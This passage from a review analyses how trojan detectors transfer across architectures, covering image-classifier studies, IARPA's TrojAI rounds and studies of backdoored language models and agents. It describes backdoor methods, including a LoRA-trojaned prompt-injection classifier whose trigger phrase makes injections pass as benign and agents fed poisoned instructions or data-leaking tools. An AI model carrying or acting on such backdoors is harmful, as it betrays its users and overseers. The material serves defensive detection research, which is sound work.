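| SENet18, ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

ArcGen scored 0.90 on EfficientNetB0 without being tuned on it. The trojans in those models are therefore detectable, and most of the shortfall in the main results, where the score was 0.62, must come from the choice of tuning architectures. MNTD scored at most 0.68 on EfficientNetB0, so it is still unclear whether the same is true of MNTD.

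Adding MobileNetV2 to the tuning set helped on both unseen architectures. This makes sense because all three are compact designs built around depthwise convolutions, which process each channel separately and take less compute than standard convolutions. A developer who expects to scan compact networks should probably tune on at least one.

More surprisingly, adding the simple network to SENet18, ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 made detection worse. On EfficientNetB0, ArcGen's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.73 and MNTD's from 0.68 to 0.56. Both detectors also did worse on ShuffleNetV2, and ULPs did worse on both architectures. Yang and colleagues note that more architectures don't always give better results, and leave the reason to future work. One guess is that the simple network's trojans have distinctive signs that are so easy to recognise that the detector learns them at the expense of more general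 ones.

The main results used the only three-architecture set without MobileNetV2. Yang and colleagues say they chose it at random, and there's no reason to doubt this, but any of the other three sets would have given both MNTD and ArcGen better results on ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0.

### A detector that learns from no family

MM-BD isn't tuned on any model family, yet its scores varied widely. They ranged from 0.49 to 0.96 on traffic signs, and on ImageNet from about chance on the vision transformers to 0.94 on SENet18.

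On models with BadNets trojans, MM-BD, which needs no tuning models, had a higher average score than MNTD on the unseen architectures for each of the three smaller datasets. On traffic signs, MM-BD averaged 0.68 and MNTD averaged 0.53. On ImageNet, MNTD did better, averaging 0.76 to MM-BD's 0.64.

All 18 MM-BD scores on the smaller datasets are multiples of 1/512, to the four decimal places given. Normal AUCs would almost never fit that pattern so consistently, but it is what one would expect if MM-BD had produced only a yes-or-no output for each of 256 clean and 256 trojaned models. Each "AUC" would then be just the average of the true positive and true negative rates.

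If this reading is right, the comparison is unfair to MM-BD. The other detectors' AUCs would measure how well they rank models, while MM-BD's would also depend on its fixed threshold. Its score of 0.49 on EfficientNetB0 could mean that it can't tell clean models from trojaned ones, or that it flagged almost all or almost none of them, which recalibrating the threshold might fix. A tester with the models could settle this by computing the AUC from MM-BD's *p*-values.

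### New classes and new attacks

In practice, a new architecture often comes with other changes. To test this on ImageNet, Yang and colleagues tuned ArcGen and MNTD on classifiers for ten classes and evaluated them on classifiers for ten different classes.

| Detector | Seen architectures, same classes | Seen architectures, new classes | Unseen architectures, same classes | Unseen architectures, new classes |
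|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcGen | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| MNTD | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

These scores are averages over both attacks. New classes made almost no difference on seen architectures but lowered both detectors' scores by about 0.10 on unseen ones. Each change alone seemed nearly harmless, so testing them only one at a time would have given too optimistic a result. With 64 trojaned models per attack and architecture, any single score is rough, but each average for the unseen architectures covers ten scores, and the two detectors' results are similar.

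The pattern is similar for new attacks. Yang and colleagues tried three that were absent from the tuning set: SIG, which adds faint stripes; WaNet, which slightly warps the picture; and BppAttack, which reduces its colour depth. On the seen architectures, SENet18 and ResNet18, MNTD's AUC was between 0.93 and 1.00 for all three. On unseen architectures it fell to between 0.59 and 0.88, while ArcGen scored between 0.72 and 0.94. ULPs were often close to chance or below it on the unseen architectures. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025) write in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* that ULPs and MNTD perform well on known attacks but fail on new ones. That criticism fits ULPs better than MNTD, which did well against new attacks on seen architectures.

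How poorly a detector transfers also depends on the attack. On unseen MobileNetV2 traffic-sign models, MNTD scored 0.57 for BadNets but 0.83 for WaNet and 0.88 for BppAttack. The 0.30 transfer gap therefore applies to patch trojans in traffic-sign models and could be much smaller for other attacks.

Yang and colleagues also looked for direct evidence that trojans share some effect across architectures. They trained trojaned models with an extra penalty that pushed ArcGen's features apart for different architectures and together for the same one. The models learned the normal task but not the trojan, whose attack success rate stayed near zero. Yang and colleagues conclude that most signs of a trojan don't depend on the architecture. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the penalty may simply have been strong enough to disrupt the trojan's training, and the experiment covered only five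 sets of three architectures.

### How far to trust the comparison

ArcGen, MNTD and ULPs were all tuned on the same architectures and apparently the same models, but the two older detectors may not have been at their best. MNTD scored 0.69 and 0.74 on seen CIFAR-10 architectures for patch and blended trojans, compared with 0.92 and 0.95 in its original paper. ULPs scored 0.64 on seen ResNet18 traffic-sign models, while Kolouri and colleagues had reported 0.96. In the original papers, MNTD was tuned on one small architecture at a time, with over twice as many shadow models in total, and ULPs were tested on trojans more like those in their tuning set. These differences could explain the lower scores, but so could poor training of the older detectors. MNTD trained for only 50 passes through the models. For ArcGen, Yang and colleagues give 90 passes in their list of settings and 300 in their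 comparison of training requirements.

They also don't describe a separate set of models for choosing ArcGen's settings. They varied two of the main settings on traffic signs and performance held up well, which limits how much a lucky choice could have helped. They also used the same settings on all four datasets, which is reassuring. But if they looked at results on MobileNetV2 or ShuffleNetV2 while developing the method, those architectures weren't entirely unseen. This would be a bigger problem for the basic design than for the settings, and harder for outsiders to detect.

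Five runs are better than one, but the scores come without any measure of their spread. Two MNTD results that both seem to use the simple network and SENet18 for tuning give a rough idea of it. Their AUCs on the unseen ResNet18 are 0.74 and 0.69. Differences of 0.05 between tuning sets may therefore be noise, but the 0.30 gap for MobileNetV2 is far too large to be.

ArcGen's results are all AUCs, so they don't show how many clean models of an unseen architecture it would flag at the threshold set on its tuning families.

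The most serious limit is the small number of held-out families. The main results on the smaller datasets cover three unseen architectures, all compact convolutional networks. The experiments with different tuning combinations also hold out the simple network, SENet18 and ResNet18, but only for traffic signs, and SENet18 and ResNet18 are closely related. The ImageNet experiments add vision transformers. That makes perhaps five distinct families, which shows that ArcGen can transfer but is far too few to predict its score on another new architecture.

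There seems to be no independent replication yet. The older dog-and-cat experiment is the closest check on MNTD's transfer, but it predates ArcGen and used much easier conditions. Yang and colleagues have published their code and promised to release their models, so another group could start by filling the most obvious gap in the traffic-sign results, which is tuning on EfficientNetB0. That would take 512 new models, which eight GPUs could train in 16 hours at the 15 minutes per model that Yang and colleagues report.

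## Results across rounds of the TrojAI programme

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in 2019 and started it in 2020. According to the programme's web page, *TrojAI*, the goal was software that could detect trojans quickly, accurately and robustly in finished models. The programme covered image, language, cybersecurity and game-playing models, partly to explore how well detection methods generalise. This range is much wider than the ArcGen experiment's, but most tests compared architectures the teams could already tune on.

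### How the rounds worked

TrojAI ran in rounds, 24 of them on detection. The first four, from June 2020 to February 2021, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered language tasks, object detection, malware classifiers, reinforcement learning and large language models. For each round, NIST built a training set that the teams could tune on, a hidden test set used to rank detectors on the leaderboard, and a second hidden set, the "holdout" set, for the best detectors.

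As Majurski and colleagues explained in 2020, each team packed its detector into a container (a file that holds a program and the software it needs). NIST ran the container on the hidden models and posted the results on a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues write that the teams were not sent the test models because people could have studied them by hand, while the programme's aim was automatic detection. Keeping the containers also meant that NIST could rerun old detectors later.

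The target in the early rounds was a cross-entropy of 0.345, half the loss of a detector that always outputs a probability of 0.5. Reaching it wasn't easy, even with training models from the same round. In round 4, the team Perspecta-PurdueRutgers submitted three detectors that did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets. Its next detector did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and beat the target. The first three had overfitted to particular models, so they would have been unlikely to work on a new family.

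### Running detectors on other rounds' models

Reese and colleagues ran the detectors submitted in rounds 2, 3 and 4 (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from all three rounds. They present the results as heat maps and describe them in words, without giving numbers. The table summarises their descriptions of the three teams that did best.

| Detectors from | Team | On round 2 models | On round 3 models | On round 4 models |
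|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good | Slight transfer | Poor |
| Round 2 | TrinitySRITrojAI | Good | Slight transfer | Slight transfer |
| Round 3 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good for several detectors | Good | No detector transferred well |
| Round 3 | ARM-UCSD | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Round 3 | TrinitySRITrojAI | A little better than ARM-UCSD | A little worse than ARM-UCSD | A little better than ARM-UCSD |
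| Round 4 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good for some detectors | Fair for some detectors | Good |
| Round 4 | TrinitySRITrojAI | Poor | Poor | Good |

Perspecta-PurdueRutgers improved from round to round. Its round 2 detectors worked well on one set of models, while some of its round 4 detectors were at least fair on all three sets. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme. TrinitySRITrojAI didn't improve in the same way, and its round 4 detectors did badly on both older sets.

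Newer detectors did better on older models, but by round 4 the teams had already had the training models from rounds 2 and 3. A better test of transfer is to run an old detector on newer models, and no team's detectors did well at that. Even the round 3 detectors from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers that worked on two sets of models failed on the third. The team seems to have learned to cover more kinds of model once it had seen them, which is useful but isn't evidence that its detectors would work on a new kind.

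The heat maps show cross-entropy, which doesn't distinguish threshold failures from ranking failures. A detector that gave every clean model a score of 0.8 and every trojaned model 0.95 would have an AUC of 1, but its cross-entropy on a balanced set would be 0.83, worse than always answering 0.5. Some of the failed transfers might therefore have needed only recalibration, and AUCs for the same runs would show which ones.

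It's also unclear which change between rounds caused the failures. The task was the same, since all three rounds used classifiers for synthetic traffic signs. Adversarial training, which began in round 3, is an obvious candidate, and a separate causal analysis in the final report linked it to the scores of the best detectors in rounds 4 and 6. However, the sensitivity analysis described below found that the method of adversarial training had almost no effect in round 6. The two analyses used different detectors and statistics, and neither establishes what caused the failures in the cross-round test.

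Combining detectors didn't solve the problem of generalising to new models. For rounds 1 to 9, Reese and colleagues trained two kinds of model to merge the scores of the best detectors into one. The merged detectors usually had the lowest cross-entropy on the test models, but those were apparently the models used to fit the merging step. Results on the holdout models were much less consistent. In round 3, one merged detector's cross-entropy rose only from 0.165 on the test models to 0.171 on the holdout models, but in round 2 the same method's rose from 0.267 to 0.716. Across all nine rounds, the loss changed by an average of 51% or 60% between the two sets, depending on the method, compared with 14% for the best single detectors. Many of the detectors made similar mistakes, so merging them added less information than merging the same number of detectors with independent errors would have.

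In round 15, which covered question answering, Reese and colleagues tested the teams' detectors on models whose trojans worked much less reliably than those in the official test set. Most detectors' AUCs fell only slightly, with a median drop of less than 0.05. In a similar test on 12 large language models, four detectors that had a perfect AUC on the official test set did worse by varying amounts, and the worst fell to about chance.

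### Measuring the effect of architecture

Reese and colleagues also studied which model properties affected detectors' accuracy. For each detector, they trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, to predict from a model's properties whether the detector would classify that model correctly. The properties included the architecture, the number of classes, the trigger and the training settings. They then used Shapley values to estimate how much each property contributed to each prediction.

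A property's Shapley value is the change in a prediction when that property becomes known, averaged over every order in which the properties could become known. Suppose a detector is right 85% of the time overall. For one model, the tree's prediction is 87% if only the architecture is known, 75% if only the number of training epochs is known, and 76% if both are known. Learning the architecture adds 2 points if it comes first and 1 point if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.5 points. The value for epochs is −10.5 points, the average of −10 and −11. The two values add up to −9 points, the change from 85% to 76%.

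Reese and colleagues averaged the absolute size of each property's effect over models and detectors. In round 4, the average was only 0.54 percentage points for architecture, compared with 8.4 points for the share of training data with the trigger and 5.4 for the number of classes. They found similarly small effects of architecture in several other rounds.

| Round | Task | Teams analysed | Effect of architecture |
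|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (February 2021) | Image classification | 2 | 0.54 points on average |
| 6 (April 2021) | Sentiment classification | 3 | 2 points or less |
| 9 (January 2022) | Three language tasks | 4 | 2 points or less |
| 10 (August 2022) | Object detection | 10 | 2 points or less |
| 11 (September 2022) | Image classification | 6 | Low on average, but large for some teams |
| 13 (February 2023) | Object detection | 3 | 2 points or less |
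| 15 (August 2023) | Question answering | 3 | 74% accuracy on TinyRoBERTa, 94% on MobileBERT |

Each sentiment model in round 6 had a standard language model, such as DistilBERT, that turned the text into numbers, followed by a smaller classifier that contained the trojan. The analysis treated the choice of language model as a separate property from architecture, so the "2 points or less" for architecture doesn't include differences between language models. Detectors were right on 85% of the models that used DistilBERT and 90% of the others.

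Reese and colleagues described the effect of architecture in round 11 as low across the six teams, but three teams' accuracies varied noticeably between architectures.

| Team | MobileNetV2 | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI-2 | 77% | 88% | 83% |
| Perspecta-IUB | 67% | 95% | 77% |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | 84% | 83% | 76% |

Perspecta-IUB's detectors were 67% accurate on MobileNetV2, 28 points lower than on ResNet50. The published margin of error for the 67% is 2.7 points, but this treats the results of the team's 16 detectors as independent, when many of them could misclassify the same difficult model. If all 16 always agreed, the effective sample would be the 72 or so MobileNetV2 models, and the margin would be about 11 points, which is still too small to explain the gap.

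Reese and colleagues suggest that newer architectures, such as the vision transformer, are harder to classify than older ones like ResNet50. All three teams' results fit this. But two of the teams found MobileNetV2 harder than the vision transformer, even though it is older, so age can't be the whole explanation.

In round 15, the 20-point gap in accuracy between TinyRoBERTa and MobileBERT is also hard to attribute to chance, even if the detectors made the same mistakes, because the round had about 80 models of each architecture. The published figures imply an accuracy of about 82% on the third architecture, which seems to be the standard-sized RoBERTa. The 8-point gap between the two sizes of RoBERTa is much less certain.

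Network size and design also affected detection accuracy in the malware rounds, but the effects seen in round 12 reversed in round 17. In round 12, on PDF malware, detectors were right on 83% of networks with seven or more layers and 90% of shallower ones. In round 17, on Android malware, they were right on 95% of networks with five or more layers and 87% of shallower ones. Networks with the tanh activation function were easier to classify correctly than others in round 12 and harder in round 17.

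### Why the average effect can be misleading

A small average effect can hide a large failure on one architecture. Suppose a test set has 20 equally common architectures, and a detector is 90% accurate on 19 of them but 70% accurate on the last. Its overall accuracy is 89%. If architecture is the only property that matters, its Shapley value is 1 point for models of the first 19 architectures and −19 points for models of the last one. The average absolute value is 1.9 points. Reese and colleagues describe effects of 2 points or less as "no sensitivity", so they would describe this detector as insensitive to architecture even though it is 20 points less accurate on one architecture than on the others.

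Averaging over teams similarly hides differences between detectors. In round 11, architecture mattered a great deal for Perspecta-IUB's detector and less for the others, so someone choosing a detector needs the figure for each one they are considering rather than an average across teams.

The choice of detectors also made a small effect more likely. By default, Reese and colleagues analysed only detectors with a cross-entropy below 0.5 and an AUC of at least 0.85 on the round's hidden models. This filter makes sense for studying what makes trojans hard to find, because a detector that guesses reveals little about that, but it removes many of the detectors that depend heavily on architecture. For example, a detector might give only two scores and be right about 95% of the models from two architectures but only 50% of those from a third. If the three architectures are equally common and the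 detector does equally well on clean and trojaned models, its AUC is 0.80 and it is excluded.

The bar for including detectors in the analysis made a large difference in round 13. Only one team met it, so Reese and colleagues loosened it to include detectors from two more. These weaker detectors were about three times as sensitive across the properties studied, although architecture still had little effect. In the October 2024 round on large language models, every detector had an AUC below 0.6, and Reese and colleagues left the round out of their analysis. Their conclusion that detectors are often insensitive to architecture therefore doesn't cover large language models, where detection was least successful.

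Most importantly, the analysis measured differences among architectures that the teams could normally tune on, so we can infer little from it about unseen ones. In Yang and colleagues' traffic-sign experiments, for instance, MNTD did well on all four architectures in its tuning set, but its AUC on MobileNetV2 fell by 0.30 when they left that architecture out of the set.

A low sensitivity in TrojAI is consistent with a large transfer gap in Yang and colleagues' experiments. A team with labelled ResNets and MobileNets can adjust its detector until it works on both, and may even write separate code for each. The sensitivity analysis measures the detector after this tuning, so it can't show how the detector would have performed on MobileNets if the team had had none to tune on.

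The same reasoning applies to the large differences. Perspecta-IUB's 67% on MobileNetV2 doesn't measure a transfer gap, because there is no score for the same detectors with MobileNetV2 left out of their tuning. The trojans in the MobileNetV2 models may have been harder to find, or the team may have put more effort into ResNet50. The figure is also an accuracy at a fixed threshold, so it could reflect a badly chosen threshold rather than a failure to rank trojaned models above clean ones.

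Another problem with the decision trees is that their reported scores may be inflated. Reese and colleagues report that the trees predicted the detectors' successes with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 95% or more in most rounds, and take this as a reason for relative confidence in the results. But they set no limit on the size of the trees and calculated the F1 score on a dataset that included the models used to train them, so a large tree could score well by memorising its training data. The F1 score also tends to be high when most of a detector's predictions are correct: for a detector that is right 85% of the time, a "tree" that always predicts success has an F1 score of 92%. The simple accuracies for each architecture don't depend on the trees, so they are easier to trust than the Shapley values.

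Triggers often made a bigger difference than architecture. In round 11, detectors were over 20 points less accurate on trojaned models without photo-filter triggers than on those with them. In round 9, they caught only 32% of the models with one kind of phrase trigger. A detector's score can change sharply between rounds with different triggers, even if the detector handles every architecture equally well.

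### The detectors that couldn't load newer models

Rounds 4 and 11 both used image classifiers, but the sensitivity analysis found that trojans were harder to detect in less accurate models in round 4 and in more accurate models in round 11. The rounds were eighteen months apart, and both the detectors and the models had changed. Running the old detectors on the new models would have shown whether the difference came from the detectors.

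Reese and colleagues tried this, but the change in PyTorch mentioned earlier stopped the old detectors from loading the newer models. The containers probably contributed to the problem. Each one preserves the software its detector was submitted with, which makes old results easy to reproduce on old models, but that software includes an old version of PyTorch that may not be able to read files from a newer one. To compare detectors over several years, a programme could save each model's weights in a simple format that doesn't depend on the library version, along with code that rebuilds the architecture. Alternatively, it could update the old containers and check that they still give the same scores on the old models.

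Even a successful run wouldn't have isolated the effect of the newer architectures, because round 11 also had up to four triggers per model instead of two.

### Transfer between domains

Reese and colleagues conclude that generalisation between domains is limited. A technique that works on images often fails on language, they write, because the data and model structures are so different. Even when the idea carried over, as with trigger inversion, the teams had to rework the detector.

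This conclusion rests mostly on the teams' experience, because the testers couldn't measure transfer between domains directly. Most detectors accepted only one kind of model and task. An object-detection scanner, for example, can't return a meaningful score for a sentiment classifier. The cross-round test therefore had to stay within image classification.

Some teams did well in almost every domain. Reese and colleagues list qualifying detectors for 16 rounds, and Perspecta-PurdueRutgers had at least one in 15 of them, covering images, text, malware and reinforcement learning. To qualify, a detector had to clear a performance bar, which Reese and colleagues sometimes loosened. The team submitted new detectors for each round and had new labelled models to tune them on, so its record is good evidence that skilled people can adapt trojan detection to many domains, but not that any one of its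 detectors would work in a domain it wasn't built for.

One remaining need, according to Reese and colleagues, is for detectors that generalise across tasks, modalities and architectures "without significant re-tuning". They also propose retraining the best detectors on other rounds' models to study generalisation, which the programme hadn't done systematically. The containers submitted for official results already had to support retraining, so much of the software for such a study exists. A manageable version would take several round 11 detectors that had done well in blind tests and retrain each one twice, once with vision transformers in the tuning set and once without, using the same number of tuning models each time. The transfer gap would be the difference between each detector's two AUCs on the round's hidden vision transformers.

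## Results across language model families

TrojAI provides little evidence about large language models. The sensitivity analysis excluded them, and the April 2024 round had only 12 models to test on. Since then, several researchers have tested detectors on more than one family of language model, but only some of them applied a detector tuned on one family to another. Some of the detectors also classify a single prompt or a record of an agent's actions instead of a whole model.

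### What changes from one family to the next

Model families differ in their tokenizers and chat templates, which affect how a trigger reaches the model. They also differ in number of layers and hidden size (the length of the vector that represents each token inside the network), which determine how many weight matrices a detector has to read and their shapes.

The attacker's method of fine-tuning matters too. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the base model's weights frozen and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Where the base model would compute *W*₀*x*, the adapted model computes

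*W*₀*x* + (α/*r*)*BAx*,

where *A* and *B* are the trained matrices, *r* is the rank of the adapter and α is a scaling constant. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 4.2 million.

People often share an adapter as a separate file, so a detector can read exactly what the fine-tuning changed. If someone has merged the adapter into the base model or used full fine-tuning, the detector needs the original base model to compute the change. The weights of adapters for different families don't correspond one to one. With seven adapted matrices per layer, an adapter for Llama 3.2 1B has 112 pairs of *A* and *B* matrices, and one for Qwen 2.5 1.5B has 196.

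### Agent behaviour on six models

*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) reports the most discouraging result. The study used six models current in November 2025: two from OpenAI (GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS 120B), Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each ran as an agent on 100 tasks, such as web research and debugging. Sanna recorded about 200 traces per model, half of them backdoored, and summarised each with 51 features, including the time between steps, the order of tool calls and the size of the outputs.

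Sanna then trained a random forest on 160 traces from one model and tested it on 40 held-out traces from each of the six models. Sanna repeated this for every model, producing a six-by-six matrix of results.

| Training traces | Test traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model | The same model | 92.7% |
| One model | The other five models | 49.2% |
| One model each, with the six detectors voting | All six models | 62.8% |
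| All six models | All six models | 89.8% |
| All six models, with the model's identity as a feature | All six models | 90.6% |

Sanna made the backdoored traces by either putting three to five malicious examples into the agent's instructions or replacing its tools with versions that leaked data. Sanna calls the first method data poisoning, but the models' weights stayed the same, and backdoors in the weights are explicitly excluded from the study. The models were therefore not trojaned in the sense used so far. The result is about monitoring agents, and it can't show how well a scanner for finished models would transfer.

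Sanna checked by hand that, in every backdoored trace, the trigger had fired, the agent had attempted the malicious action, and at least two features were more than one standard deviation from the benign average. The last check probably excluded too few traces to make detection artificially easy. If the features were roughly normally distributed, an ordinary benign trace would have about 16 features that far from the average.

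The 49.2% accuracy may reflect a threshold failure rather than random guessing. The best of the 30 transfers between models reached 54.0%. If the detectors had been guessing independently on 40 traces each, we would expect the best of 30 to reach about 65% by chance. Scores this close to 50% are what we would expect if each detector gave nearly all of a new model's traces the same label, since half of them were backdoored. Many of the features could cause this. Sanna reached all six models through one online service, and acknowledges that the timing features may reflect each provider's hardware and network as well as the model. If every trace from a new model is slow, a detector may label them all malicious. AUCs for the 30 transfers would show whether recalibration could help.

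Sanna attributes most of the gap to the timing features. Five of the ten timing features varied greatly between models, while none of the 15 features that describe the order of actions did. This explanation is plausible, but Sanna doesn't report testing it directly by removing the timing features and recomputing the matrix.

Adding the model's identity made very little difference. Training on all six models had already raised the accuracy to 89.8%, and the identity feature added 0.8 points, or about two of the 240 test traces. The precision and recall that Sanna gives for this last detector imply an accuracy of about 93% instead of 90.6%, a discrepancy larger than the claimed improvement. The detector was also trained on all six models, so its accuracy doesn't show whether variety in the training data helps with an unseen model. Sanna would have had to train on five models and test on the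 sixth to find out.

### A threshold carried from Qwen to Llama

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, May 2026) reported a much more encouraging result for adapters. Each adapter turned a language model into a classifier for prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. The trojaned adapters had learned to call an injection benign if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to a numbered technical document about the internet. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 25 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones were enough to make the trigger work every time, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed at about 96%.

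Lelle's detector puts candidate phrases in front of known injections and records how often the adapter changes its answer to "benign". Its two statistics are the average success rate over all the phrases and the gap between that average and the most successful phrase's rate. Lelle set the thresholds at roughly the highest values seen in four clean Qwen adapters, which were 0.008 for the average and 0.025 for the gap. With these thresholds, each statistic detected all 30 trojaned Qwen adapters, even when the phrases didn't include the exact trigger. When Lelle removed every phrase that mentioned an RFC and reset the thresholds, the two statistics detected 26 and 25 of the 30.

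Lelle then repeated the attack on Llama 3.2 1B with the same task, data, trigger and adapter rank, and applied the Qwen thresholds to four adapters.

| Llama adapter | Attack success rate | Average (threshold 0.008) | Gap (threshold 0.025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 0.005 | 0.012 |
| Trojaned, seed 1 | 27–30% | 0.149 | 0.168 |
| Trojaned, seed 2 | 88–97% | 0.378 | 0.589 |
| Trojaned, seed 42 | 72–90% | 0.330 | 0.603 |

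All four verdicts were correct, and the trojaned adapters scored far above both thresholds. But with only four verdicts, the exact 95% confidence interval for accuracy is 40% to 100%. The test is especially weak on false positives because only one adapter was clean. A detector that flagged half of all clean Llama adapters would have had an even chance of classifying that one correctly. The thresholds also gave correct verdicts on a larger, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but that test also had only one clean adapter.

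Lelle also changed the detector's phrase list, from about 20 phrases when setting the thresholds to 41 when testing Llama. Both statistics depend on the list, but the margins here are too wide for the longer list to have changed the verdicts.

The two families also learned different triggers from the same poisoned data. The Qwen adapters responded to almost any mention of an RFC. Phrases that began with a lower-case "per" triggered the two Llama adapters with strong trojans about 90% of the time or more, while other phrases triggered them 6% to 10% of the time. Lelle had included "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" as a meaningless control, but it triggered them 85% to 90% of the time because Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces that start with the same "per" token.

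The transfer to the three trojaned Llama adapters probably didn't depend on luck. Although 16 of the 41 phrases happened to begin with "per", the other 25 had average success rates of 6% to 10% on these adapters, so the average would probably have exceeded the 0.8% threshold without those 16.

Changing the trigger seems to have hurt the detector more than changing the model family. Lelle trained additional adapters on the original Qwen model with a trigger about an administrator's override code. This trojan responded only to phrases close to its trigger, and when the list contained no such phrases, the gap statistic failed entirely. A scanner with these thresholds might therefore miss a new trigger on the original model even if it works on a new family.

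### Weight statistics on the same adapters

Lelle also tried to detect the trojans from the adapters' weights alone. For each adapted matrix, the detector computes the Frobenius norm of the change and divides it by √(*nm*), where *n* and *m* are the matrix's dimensions, to remove the effect of matrix size. The adapter's score is a summary statistic of these values, such as their mean or standard deviation.

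| Statistic | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the norms | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Mean of the norms | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Ratio of attention norms to feed-forward norms | 0.992 | 0.526 | 0.778 |
| Adapters tested (clean, trojaned) | 4, 30 | 4, 19 | 3, 3 |

These are AUCs. A developer who had tuned on the small Qwen model would have chosen the standard deviation, which was close to useless on the other two models. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried exceeded 0.70 on the larger Qwen model, so the detector failed within a single family. Poisoning shifted the standard deviation by about four times its natural spread among clean adapters on the small model, but by only a quarter of that spread on the larger one, where the random seed affected the weights more than poisoning did. This agrees with Reese and colleagues' finding that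 weight analysis gets weaker as networks grow.

The mean's perfect score on Llama is limited evidence that it works. With three clean and three trojaned adapters, a useless statistic would rank all the trojaned adapters above the clean ones by chance one time in 20, and Lelle tried many statistics. Four of them scored 1.000, which is more than chance would usually produce, but three of those are averages of the same kind of norm and would tend to succeed together.

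On the small Qwen model, the standard deviation had an AUC of 1.000 at adapter ranks 8, 16 and 32. But its values rose with rank, so the threshold from rank 16 (10.52 in the units below) was useless at ranks 8 and 32.

| Rank | Clean adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | Trojaned adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | Clean adapters flagged | Trojaned adapters caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
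| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | 0 of 4 | 30 of 30 |
| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

An adapter normally comes with a settings file that gives its rank, so the user can easily correct for rank by calibrating on clean adapters of the same rank. But a tester who compared a rank-8 Qwen adapter with a rank-32 Llama adapter could easily mistake an effect of rank for a difference between the families.

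### Internal features shared between backdoors

A detector might transfer better if different trojans used the same internal mechanisms. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for such mechanisms with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder represents a layer's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

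The researchers ran triggered prompts through a backdoored version of Qwen3-8B and its clean base model, and ranked the features by how much their average activity differed between the two. They repeated this for three backdoors: one that produced harmful answers, one that locked the model behind a password and one that inserted a fixed message. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors. With about 65,000 features, even one such overlap would be very unlikely by chance.

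The features also affected the model's behavior. Suppressing one of them reduced the attack success rate by 96% for a held-out sentiment backdoor and by 79% for a backdoor that gave unsafe advice to users in certain countries. Suppressing the same feature reduced success by only 42% when the attacker had edited the weights directly instead of fine-tuning.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones on the harmful-answer backdoor, then used it unchanged on the other backdoors. They tested six models from three families (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1). The AUC ranged from 0.60 on Llama 3.1 8B to 0.81 on Gemma 3 12B. The best single feature did better than the classifier on most models, reaching 0.87, but that score is inflated if the researchers picked the feature by its results on the same prompts.

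Mahmoud and colleagues say that the classifier transfers to unseen behaviours and models. Their experiments support transfer to unseen behaviours, but they don't seem to have applied a detector trained on one family to another. Each model has its own autoencoder, so the same feature number refers to unrelated features in different models. Four of the five shared features have numbers above 25,000, which don't exist in the autoencoders for Gemma and the larger Qwen models because those have only about 16,000 features. The training method worked in all three families, but it requires a known backdoor in each new model to train on. The classifier also works only on prompts that contain the trigger, so it could monitor a deployed model but couldn't scan one before anyone uses the trigger.

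Scores can also be reversed in language models. One comparison method, which used a direction taken from the difference between clean and backdoored weights, had an AUC of 0.25 on Gemma 3 12B.

### Detectors that adjust to each model

*LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets a threshold for each new adapter instead of carrying one over. The detector runs 40 clean prompts through the adapter, selects the 5% of adapted matrices whose activity varies least, and uses the same prompts to set the threshold. It then rejects any prompt that causes unusually large, concentrated spikes in those matrices. The settings are the same for every adapter, so this resembles the recalibrated condition described earlier, except that the clean examples are prompts instead of models. Like the classifier from Mahmoud and colleagues, it flags inputs and does not classify the adapter itself.

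The LoRAScan paper tests its detector on 75 trojaned adapters for five base models. It counts the base models as five families, but Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna all belong to the Llama family. LoRAScan caught 98.5% of triggered prompts and wrongly rejected 3.4% of clean ones. Averaged over tasks, this false positive rate varied only from 1.8% on DeepSeek to 4.6% on Llama 3.

Even the lowest of these rates is well above the intended one. If clean scores were normally distributed, the threshold would reject only about 0.1% of clean prompts. One likely reason is that the detector uses the same 40 prompts to select the quietest matrices and to measure how quiet they are. Some matrices will have looked quiet on those prompts by chance, so new clean prompts seem more unusual than they are.

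Obidov and colleagues also ran ConfGuard, a detector that looks for long runs of unusually confident output. It uses one fixed rule for every model. The next table gives the results for adapters that insert negative remarks into their answers.

| Base model | LoRAScan: triggered prompts caught | LoRAScan: clean prompts flagged | ConfGuard: triggered prompts caught | ConfGuard: clean prompts flagged |
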